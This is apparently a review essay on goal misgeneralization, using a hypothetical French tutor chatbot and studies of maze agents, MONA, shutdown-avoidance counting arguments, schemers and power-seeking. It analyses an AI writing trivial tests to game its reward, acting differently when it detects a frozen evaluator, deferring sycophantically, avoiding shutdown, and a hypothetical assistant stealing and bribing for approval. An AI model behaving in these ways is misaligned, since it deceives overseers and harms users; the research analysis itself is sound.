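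Training of this kind can also weaken an aversion to influence. An averse tutor that works with real students loses 0.05 each time it refuses to give the one-sided answer, so the ratings push it towards indifference. With a frozen evaluator, the result depends on what the tutor avoids. If it avoids actual shifts in people's standards, and it can tell that the evaluator is frozen, it can give the one-sided answer in training and still refuse to give it to a real student. If it avoids that type of answer altogether, it gets lower ratings.

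The lesson from the failed speech is also ambiguous. A tutor that makes the speech to a frozen evaluator and gets 0.6 could learn not to make such speeches, or it could learn that they don't work on this evaluator. Both lessons produce the same behaviour for the rest of training, but a tutor that learned the second might try the speech on a student who can be persuaded.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of withholding credit on a language model that wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for valid, correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were demanding. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Like the tutor that argues for rough French, it lowered the standard for its own later work. When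 the researchers gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's success, the trained models scored lower on their own tests but much better on a separate set of good tests.

MONA adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be, so the model can still learn to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, which is the problem with the tutor's one-sided answer. They also note that it leaves the model with an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. And it doesn't guarantee that the model never carries out a longer scheme, only that training doesn't give it an incentive to.

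Withholding credit is also harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. An agent that cooperated lost half a point at once and gained a full point in the next round, the same structure as the tutor's speech. The researchers set the learning method to consider only the current round, which should have made the agent defect every time. Simple learners almost always did. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate. The researchers suggest that one reason is that this selection worked over a longer period than the learning inside each agent. A company that tried out several chatbots for a month and kept the one with the highest ratings could favour influence in the same way.

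Another common learning method, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It learned the value of each move from its own experience, where cooperation had usually followed cooperation, so it partly credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one. Rotating agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent, mostly solved the problem here but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender. A frozen evaluator is safer in this respect, because influence brings no later gain that any part of the training process could respond to.

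### Does the tutor have an attitude at all?

The tutor example seems to assume that the policy already has an attitude toward influence before it gets the offer. One could object that a policy that has never had a chance to influence anyone need not have one. It might form one only when a situation requires it, as a person may have no view about reporting a colleague until a colleague does something wrong.

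Shah and colleagues' definition partly supports this, because it refers only to behaviour. By that definition, the tutor's behaviour in training is consistent with all three attitudes, and there need not be a hidden fact about which one it really has.

But once training ends, the tutor's parameters determine how likely it is to give each possible reply to any input, including inputs nobody has tried. Friedl and colleagues build this into their definition of an agent, which assigns a policy to every possible change in the environment. If the tutor wasn't still learning, the developers would get the same mix of replies whether they made the offer the day before release or the day after. Even a tutor that works out its answer on the spot does so with its trained parameters. So the tutor already has a disposition to accept or decline, even if it has nothing we should call an opinion.

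The objection is stronger against the idea that this disposition must match one of the three attitudes. The tutor's behavior might be mixed, like that of the 5×5 maze network. For instance, it might persuade beginners but not advanced students. If the tutor's replies served no recognizable aim, Langosco and colleagues would class it as a device, not an agent, and any harm it did would fall outside their definition of goal misgeneralization.

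The observer can allow for a tutor with no consistent attitude by adding a fourth number to the odds, say 5:3:2:10. This halves the probability of each of the other three possibilities. The training is still no more informative, because a tutor with no consistent attitude would also have taught well every turn and earned 8.0.

To tell these possibilities apart, the developers would have to give the finished tutor many versions of the offer, varying the student, the wording and the gain. If it accepted whenever influence raised its total rating and declined otherwise, "approval-maximizing" would be a fair description. If its replies changed with the wording while the gains stayed the same, none of the three labels would help much in predicting what it would do with the next student.

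## What decides between goals that earned the same reward

In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line. They placed the line at random each time, so no corner or direction could serve as a proxy for it. For the test, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, so the mouse had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. They report that it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the path to the gem ran through the red line.

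In training, "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" had earned the same reward in every maze. The rewards didn't favour colour, so the strong preference for it had to come from inductive bias. In an earlier version of the experiment, jbkjr and Langosco trained a mouse on a yellow gem, and it also preferred colour, almost always choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

### What "yellow" was to the network

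Agents may favour colour over shape because colour is easier for a network to use, since the screen supplies it directly and the network has to work out shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers began with the original maze but noticed that the program shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. This made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so in some trials the gem may have been the only object the agent could detect. They therefore drew new objects that stayed visible after shrinking and put them in a small maze without dead ends.

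Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others kept going for the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a network can find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone. On a black background, a network that uses the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to care about colour. If the line is green, both objects show up in the green grid, and this network can go by shape. A network that uses the red grid can't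 detect the green line, so it still goes to the gem.

To check this, they tested agents on a choice between a red line and a green line, both on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choices in this test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers had expected a closer fit, so the colour grids are probably not the whole explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all. The researchers also acknowledge that their maze may have been too plain for the agents to learn anything more general.

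"Prefers colour to shape" was therefore a poor description of many of these agents, even though it predicted their behaviour in the original test. "Approval-maximizing" could be an equally poor description of a chatbot that persuades users in one test.

Chance also affects which goal a model learns. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trains one large model can't tell whether it is a similar exception. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many learned functions that fit the training data and asking a human whenever the functions disagree, though they note that requiring unanimity could make a system too cautious. A disagreement about influencing users would also stay hidden until a situation came up in which the functions gave different answers.

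### Which proxies to expect

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a suitable proxy and training varied enough to produce real skill. They consider both conditions weak, since almost any real task meets them. They expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on features that are simpler or suit the network better, or because it is "denser", meaning that the agent attains it more often.

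Langosco and colleagues give the example of human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love. A person can learn from a good meal every day, while grandchildren take decades to arrive. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

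These criteria explain results better than they predict them. It took hundreds of training runs to find out that the colour grids mattered, even though colour might seem simpler than shape. Shah and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn either. They expect inductive bias to make one goal much more likely than the other in practice, and hope that understanding it better will let researchers predict or change the outcome.

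Image classifiers also tend to rely on easy cues, which researchers call shortcut learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention classifiers that confused wolves and huskies because of snow in the background, and others that labelled skin lesions malignant because the photograph included a ruler. They also cite D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models changing only the random seed. The models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed once conditions changed. Sellam and colleagues found something similar in language models.

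*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal post from 2022, offers a geometrical guess about why training would favour simple solutions. If a network has three adjustable numbers, each possible network is a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that pursue a given goal form a flat sheet if the goal requires one number to have a particular value, and a line if it requires two. A search that moves through the space until it finds something that works is more likely to hit the sheet than the line. Simpler goals should need fewer fixed numbers, so training should find them more often.

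The post reports no experiments. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much room each solution takes up. If a rough rule already earns nearly all the reward, little may be left to push the network towards a more exact one.

### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

Without a good theory of inductive bias, one can try counting goals. Krakovna and Kramar ask what share of the goals in the training-compatible set would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and prove that, ignoring ties, it is at least n/(n+1).

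The agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, which takes it to a final state whose reward it collects once. Every other action keeps it running, and some of the states it can then reach are recurrent, meaning it can return to them repeatedly. The discount factor is how much a reward is worth compared with the same reward one step earlier. The number of recurrent states that the agent can revisit often enough for the visits, after discounting, to be worth more than a single visit is n.

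Suppose the agent can shut down or go into one of three rooms and stay there forever, and the discount factor is 0.6. One possible goal gives 10 for shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 per step in rooms A, B and C. Staying in C is worth 3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, so the agent shuts down.

Swapping the rewards for shutdown and room A makes shutdown worth 1 and room A worth 10 × 2.5 = 25, so the agent keeps running. A swap with room B or room C has the same effect. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, and no two goals that favour shutdown share a partner. With n = 3, at least 3/4 of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

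In this example, the agent keeps running under exactly 3/4 of the possible reward assignments. The rewards 10, 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed over the four states in 24 ways, and the agent shuts down only in the 6 that put the 10 on shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room would be worth 10 times the reward for one visit, so the agent would keep running in all 24.

To get from the share of goals to a prediction about a trained agent, Krakovna and Kramar make several assumptions:

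- The agent learns a goal in training and does whatever is best by that goal.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward. If every step in every room cost something, staying in a room would only add to the cost, and shutting down could be the better choice.
- The discount factor is high enough for n to be at least 1.
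- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. If room A had been part of the training, changing its reward might produce a goal that no longer fits what the agent did there.

The swaps also require that no action in training can lead to the rooms or the shutdown state, as in the side door example. This is the reverse of the last assumption.

### From shutdown to influence

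The proof works because shutdown removes all of the AI's later options, which declining to influence someone doesn't do. If the tutor doesn't make its speech in favour of rough French, the lesson continues and the tutor can still do many things with the student.

Suppose persuading the student can lead to any of three permanent situations, and declining can lead to any of three others. Under a random goal, the highest reward is equally likely to fall in either group, so half of the goals favour persuasion. To predict persuasion by counting, someone would have to show that it can lead to more permanent situations than declining can. If it could lead to nine and declining to three, persuasion would be best for 9/12 of the goals.

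Persuasion could easily close off more options than it opens. The tutor can wait until next week to talk a student out of caring about grammar, but once the student has stopped caring, it may never get them to start again. If the change is permanent, declining today keeps both outcomes possible, with some delay. Counting options then favours waiting, though it gives no reason to expect the tutor to wait forever.

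The assumption about training states also fails, because a tutor that declines goes back to ordinary teaching, which its training covered. One could defend the assumption by counting every situation with a real student as new, since the training used a frozen model. But then a training-compatible goal could assign any rewards to those situations. A tutor with such a goal chosen at random would be unlikely to teach French after release, and the developers would notice that long before they had to worry about influence.

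The theorem applies more directly when influence is the only way to avoid shutdown. Suppose a student is about to cancel, which would shut the tutor down permanently, and the tutor can prevent this only by persuading the student to stay. Cancelling is then the dead end, and the count favours persuasion if the other assumptions hold. Losing one user isn't a dead end for a chatbot with millions of them.

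### Why equal odds are a bad assumption

The tutor that forgets to teach French resembles an objection in Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The paper criticizes an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. In that argument, a very wide range of goals would give a system reason to scheme, while a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

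Belrose and Pope construct the same argument about arithmetic. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Any function that gets those 992 sums right fits the training, whatever answers it gives to the rest, and almost all such functions are useless at addition. If training picked one at random, the network would practically never learn to add, yet the network does well on sums it hasn't seen.

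A network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do this. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If a die were equally likely to come to rest in every orientation, it would often end up balanced on a corner. Similarly, if the tutor's possible attitudes are divided into three, each gets a probability of one third, but if they are divided into "influences the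 student" and "doesn't", each gets one half. Splitting one of the nine situations in two would also change the count from nine against three to ten against three.

This is a convincing argument that goals that earned the same reward aren't equally likely, but a much weaker reason to expect the intended goal. The new sums were of the same kind as the training sums, and functions that can't add get them wrong. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels, until the coin moved. Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test sets very well, even on fairly different ones. CoinRun with a moved coin is an exception, and a tutor's first chance to change a student's standards could be another.

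Networks also generalize well partly because researchers spent years looking for methods that made them do so. With addition, for example, researchers could check a network's answers to new sums at any time. They have much less practice choosing methods that produce a particular attitude toward influencing users.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a system has one true goal behind its behaviour. A frog snaps at flies and at little black dots, which are mostly the same thing in its environment. Belrose and Pope think there is no fact about which of the two the frog is really after. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Training a tutor is similar, except that its training never included a student it could persuade.

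### Power when the goal is unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right about counting while assuming less. Critics such as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had already argued that the existing theorems lend little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney imagines an agent that makes the best choices by its own goal, and an observer who can't rule out any goal. The observer has no reason to think that the agent favours one outcome over another, but assumes that it isn't indifferent between all of them.

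By the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other allows and something more. He proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the option with more power. By this definition, a tutor that can persuade a student only once, and permanently, has more power before doing so than afterwards, provided it loses nothing by waiting.

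However, most choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. In his proof, an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule one out, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, since this makes a good result certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, since a 1/2 chance is better than 1/3.

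A tutor might have to choose between persuading the student, which would make a rave review more likely, and ordinary teaching, which would rule out a complaint. A tutor that wanted only rave reviews would persuade, and one that wanted only to avoid complaints would teach. Knowing that both like having power over their ratings wouldn't help an observer predict what a given tutor would choose.

Tarsney thinks his results predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal. Making one student less fussy about grammar gives an agent far less power than that. He also accepts that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, though an observer who knows nothing about its goals has no reason to think this more likely than an attraction to power. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

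### Whether training makes an agent want reward

A counting argument treats training as a draw from a list of goals. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) instead starts from how reward changes a network, by making certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot gets better at recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. It may also work out that the button is the source of the reward. But it has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button itself.

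Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Reward, like the colour of the yellow line, was present every time the agent did the right thing, but so were many other things. On this view, training can select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it.

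If the robot bumped into the button early in training, it would learn to press it more often. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. If the robot cares about putting trash away by then, it should leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

A fixed evaluator works much like keeping the button out of reach, because the tutor can't stumble on the benefits of making its rater easier to please. But the robot's later reason to leave the button alone doesn't apply to the tutor. Persuading a student changes the student's standards, but if the tutor is no longer learning, its own aims stay the same. Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that the tutor will seek influence for the sake of ratings, but no reason to think it will avoid influence that serves some other aim.

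Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the world to plan with. This includes the method Langosco and colleagues used to train their agents, but not PlaNet, which compares plans by the reward it expects from them. Turner also leaves open whether the argument applies to networks that start out as pretrained language models. Others disagree with him more broadly. A question on an online forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

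### The simplest tutor

The tutor might have learned to get high ratings, to be useful to students by their existing standards, or just to repeat the kinds of explanation and correction that had scored well. The last is a habit that involves no attitude toward influencing students.

"Get high ratings" is the shortest of these goals to write down, but Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" is ambiguous, and a goal that is short in English may be hard for a network to learn. It is more useful to compare what the network would have to compute for each goal. To decide to give its speech about rough French, a tutor pursuing high ratings has to predict how the speech will change the student's standards and how much the changed standards will add to later ratings. With a frozen evaluator, this prediction never increased its reward. Aversion also requires the tutor to predict changes in standards,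 and then to give up some of its rating to prevent them, while the habit requires no such prediction or sacrifice.

Usefulness is hard to learn because the tutor has to work out what the student has understood. By the criteria of Langosco and colleagues, signs that the student is pleased are a more likely proxy. "Thanks, that's much clearer" is easier to detect than a grasp of the subjunctive, and the student can say it in every turn, while an exam comes once a term. A tutor that had learned to seek these signs would give the one-sided answer about grammar drills, because it pleases the student immediately. It would probably not make the speech, whose benefits come only through changing the student.

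The most likely result for a narrowly trained tutor is therefore a habit that looks like indifference in these two tests, at least if one-sided answers were available in training and scored well there. This is a low-confidence prediction. If the habit fits the training but leaves open how the tutor responds to an offer of influence, that response could depend on the random seed, as the choice between the gem and the green line did.

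A general assistant may turn out differently. Turner acknowledges that broad training could strengthen thinking about reward, because it can help with every task, while a task-specific skill helps only with its own. Working out what the rater will like is useful whether an assistant is writing code, planning a holiday or comforting someone after a bad day, but a French tutor's habits are of little use in most of that work.

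Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that has learned this kind of goal. It wants people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code into a project. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the assistant learns more about the world and its own place in it, it finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Its goal stays the same while its understanding of how to achieve it improves. Shah and colleagues say the story is quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

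Turner adds that broad training selects just as strongly for assistants that just do each task well. Researchers could find out which goal broad training favours by training hundreds of assistants with different random seeds and offering each a chance to influence its users. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could run an equivalent experiment because each of their agents took about 40 minutes to train on a graphics processor, but they consider such experiments infeasible for the largest models.

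## Means learned as ends: keys, partners and needless questions

Some proxies are steps that help an agent earn the reward, unlike the colour of the yellow line, which only accompanied the mouse's reward. An agent may take such a step thousands of times in training, with reward following soon afterwards, and then keep taking it when it no longer helps.

### Keys without chests

Langosco and colleagues built the maze game Keys and Chests from a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up keys and uses them to open chests, and each chest uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward, so a key is worthless unless a chest is left to open.

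The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Each key opens one chest, so collecting every key was always sensible in training. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, however, an agent can use only three of the keys.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues point out that this lowers its discounted reward. They used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour for extra keys would reduce the last chest's value to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of what it would otherwise be.

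Occasionally, the agent also tried to collect keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened. This is partly a capability failure, because the agent mistook a display for part of the maze. But it also suggests that the sight of a key attracted the agent whether or not it needed one.

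Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They think it may have learned this goal because keys are more common than opened chests. A plausible mechanism involves the critic, which estimates future reward. If finding a key usually leads to one more open chest, the critic's estimate should rise as soon as the agent picks up a key. That rise makes similar moves more likely, even before the agent has opened a chest. The habit of going for keys then remains after training.

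The evidence here is weaker than for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent "routinely" put keys first, and they show that it earned much less in the test mazes than in the training mazes. But the agent still opened chests, and "get all the keys, then open all the chests" would describe much of its behaviour. That description would also explain the trouble with the display, since an agent that counted those keys as uncollected would never finish the first stage. If it is right, the agent takes the key-collecting stage too far but doesn't necessarily prefer keys to chests.

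### Following a bad partner

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that could learn a task by watching someone else do it. They used the 3D environment with coloured spheres in which Shah and colleagues later turned the agent's view upside down.

The agent has to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it isn't told. It gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each correct sphere after that. It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere, and the sequence starts again from there. Two orders are correct, one the reverse of the other, so with *n* spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(*n* − 1)!. With five spheres, that is 2/24, or 1 in 12.

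During training, a scripted expert, which knew the order, was present some of the time. The agent got no points for following the expert, although an extra training signal taught the network to predict where the expert was. Following was still by far the easiest way to earn points. Agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

The resulting agent imitated the expert very well. In 1,000 trials where the expert demonstrated one of the two correct orders, every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

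Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. In 100 runs with five spheres, the agent kept following the bot and did far worse on average than a random policy. Under the game's rules, an agent that follows the anti-expert to ten spheres gets 1 point for the first and loses 9 for the rest, for a total of −8. A random policy usually scores 0 or 1.

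The agent receives its own past reward as an input, so it could have noticed that it was going to the wrong spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes an episode in which the bot visited the spheres correctly for 900 steps and then began going wrong. The agent kept following it, even though the agent's rewards had turned from positive to negative. In another episode, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent kept repeating the route alone.

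### Could the agent have done better?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be able to do the intended task after slight tuning. With a misleading partner, the intended task is to find the order by trial and error, and it's unclear whether this agent was close to being able to do that. When Bhoopchand and colleagues left the bot out completely, the agent couldn't solve the task.

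Their measure of how much an agent gains from the expert helps to explain why. They call it cultural transmission, or CT:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The other three terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo). An agent that only follows will match the expert while the expert is present and score nothing alone, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route gets close to 1, and one that doesn't use the expert gets close to 0.

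In a simple world with four spheres, an agent's CT rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. By the end, it was testing orders for itself and using the results to find the right one. The agent that followed the anti-expert had trained in worlds that became harder as it improved, which kept its CT between 0.75 and 0.85. The expert therefore remained useful throughout training, and the agent had little pressure to become independent.

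So the failure is partly one of capability. But even without discovering the right order, the agent could have done better by stopping entering spheres and keeping its score near zero, as the agents trained without an expert had learned to do.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the agent's network that is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of whether the agent has just gained or lost a point. This also hints that the agent tracks arriving at spheres more than whether it gains or loses points there, though the researchers didn't show that the neuron determines where the agent goes.

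### A failure nobody designed

Shah and colleagues built some of their examples to display the failure, but they describe this one as found "in the wild" and credit Ed Hughes, one of the researchers who built the agent, with alerting them to it. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted the agent to imitate well and had no reason to want it to follow bad advice. They report the problem themselves as a case of "objective misgeneralisation" and call it unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

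This makes the case better evidence than Keys and Chests that ordinary training can produce such a proxy without anyone arranging it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Shah and colleagues were looking for failures and would not have reported an agent that had learned to ignore bad partners.

The circumstances are also ordinary. Developers often train a system with reliable help because it speeds up learning, and they may not think to vary how reliable the help is.

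### "What's 6?"

Both of these agents learned from rewards, whereas Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, learned a needless step from a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave it ten example dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

A language model continues the text it is given, and examples in the prompt affect which continuation is likely without changing the model's parameters. The examples play the role of training episodes in reinforcement learning, but without any reward.

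Shah and colleagues then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. They measured how likely it was to continue with a question or an answer. It generally asked for the values it needed when there were one or three unknowns, but it tended to ask a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8.

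In all ten examples, a question came before the answer, so the examples fitted both "ask for any value you don't have" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also began by describing the computer, which could handle expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it knew all the values. This description covered 6 + 2, which has no unknown variables, but the pattern in the examples had more effect.

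Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, so it wasn't copying the format of the dialogues exactly. Its answer also shows that it could do the sum. That is enough to meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which concerns only behaviour, not whether Gopher really had a goal. But the task is tiny, the researchers designed it to produce this failure, and Gopher dates from 2021, so the result is poor evidence of how often a current assistant would ask a question like this. It does show that a useful step can turn into a fixed habit without reinforcement learning.

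### Approval as a key

The French tutor could learn to value a student's thanks as an end, as with the keys. Suppose the simulated student in training says thank you only after a good explanation. Thanks and good ratings then go together, and a tutor that valued thanks for their own sake would teach just as well as one that cared about the student's French.

Real students are less strict. Some will thank a tutor for praising a mediocre essay, or for agreeing that the subjunctive is pointless. These thanks are like the surplus keys, because they no longer lead to what the designers wanted. A tutor that valued them would have a reason to influence its students to be easier to please, since they would then thank it more often.

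The Keys and Chests result supports only part of this prediction. The agent collected keys that were already in the maze, and the game gave it no way to make more. Praising a student who is hoping for praise resembles collecting those keys, but making the speech in favour of rough French, which brings its benefit only later, does not.

A tutor like this also wouldn't be strictly approval-maximizing, because it could sacrifice ratings for thanks. It might ask "Was that helpful?" after every sentence until the student got annoyed and gave it a lower rating. The agent in the maze similarly gave up some of its reward to fetch keys it couldn't use. Developers who checked only for influence that raised the tutor's ratings could miss a tutor that sought thanks even at the expense of its ratings.

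Gopher's habit suggests a milder problem. If every training lesson began with the tutor asking what the student wanted to learn, the tutor might ask even a student who had just told it, which would waste time but hardly be manipulation.

### Deferring to a mistaken user

The agent followed its anti-expert partner without trying to influence it. A chatbot that learned a similar proxy would defer to its users, even when they were wrong.

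The comparison needs care because the expert bot was a guide, not the evaluator. Points depended on the rules of the game, which the bot's behaviour happened to match. A chatbot would have a similar guide if the simulated users in its training always shared the evaluator's views. Agreeing with the user would then earn the same reward as giving a correct and useful answer.

Suppose a real student insists that the French for "I am 20" is "je suis 20 ans", a word-for-word translation from English, when the correct form is "j'ai 20 ans" (literally "I have 20 years"). A tutor that has learned to defer agrees with the student, while a tutor that wants the student to learn French explains the mistake. The explanation is user influence because it changes what the student believes, but it's the kind of influence the student asked for.

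A tutor that wants thanks might also agree with a mistaken student, because the student would like that. So seeing a tutor give in doesn't show which of the two proxies it has learned. Giving the tutor a chance to lower the student's standards could show which, if the thanks-seeking tutor plans far enough ahead. That tutor might make the speech about rough French, while the deferential one has no reason to, because it takes the student's standards as they are.

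Goal misgeneralization could also produce a system that influences people too little and fails to correct them when it should, so the cases don't all point towards manipulation.

But deference differs from indifference to influence. The indifferent tutor in the earlier example keeps scoring its work by the student's old standards, while a deferential tutor adopts whatever standards the student has now. If the student starts to think grammar doesn't matter, perhaps because of the tutor's careless remark, the deferential tutor stops teaching grammar.

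Agreeing with a mistaken student can also do harm by making the student more certain, so the tutor influences the student without aiming to. The anti-expert experiment suggests that such a tutor might keep agreeing even as the student's test marks fall, and might repeat the student's mistakes in later lessons, as the agent repeated the wrong route after its partner had left.

Before release, developers can do more about deference than about a wish to change the evaluator. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training their agent with varied partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims, so that it learns whom to follow. Similarly, the tutor could be trained with simulated students who are sometimes wrong, while a separate, fixed evaluator gives it low ratings for agreeing with their mistakes. This training can include situations that distinguish deference from other goals without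 needing an evaluator whose standards the tutor can change.

If the evaluator in those lessons rewards a clear correction, the tutor learns to disagree when the student is wrong. But if it gives the highest ratings when the student ends up agreeing, the tutor also practises changing people's minds, and could later use that skill on students who were right.

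## Agents whose own actions create the new situation

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, researchers moved the coin and the cheese between training and testing. A chatbot can create a new situation itself, because each reply may change the person who reads the next one. Krueger and colleagues call a distribution shift "auto-induced" if an algorithm's own behaviour causes it. If a crash-prediction program learns from summer data, winter snow is an ordinary distribution shift, because the program didn't cause it. If a collision alarm works so well that drivers stop crashing, the shift is auto-induced and desirable.

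### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. Shields earn no points. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

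The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200 steps. At least one monster almost always remained during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had little experience of a grid without monsters. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed the last monster some time after step 25. The researchers had changed only the length of the episode, and the agents' own skill produced the situation that was rare in their training.

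The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, gathering more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps had experienced grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

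More training on short episodes would probably not have helped. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, and its performance had levelled off by then. Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes also contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, because the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still do well for 25 steps, so the rewards did little to weaken that preference.

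The 25-step agents failed only partially. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only while there are monsters (the intended goal) to always preferring them, and these agents fell somewhere in between. One possible reason is that the number of monsters dropped during training episodes, so the agents could learn that shields matter less when fewer monsters are left and apply part of that lesson to an empty grid. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

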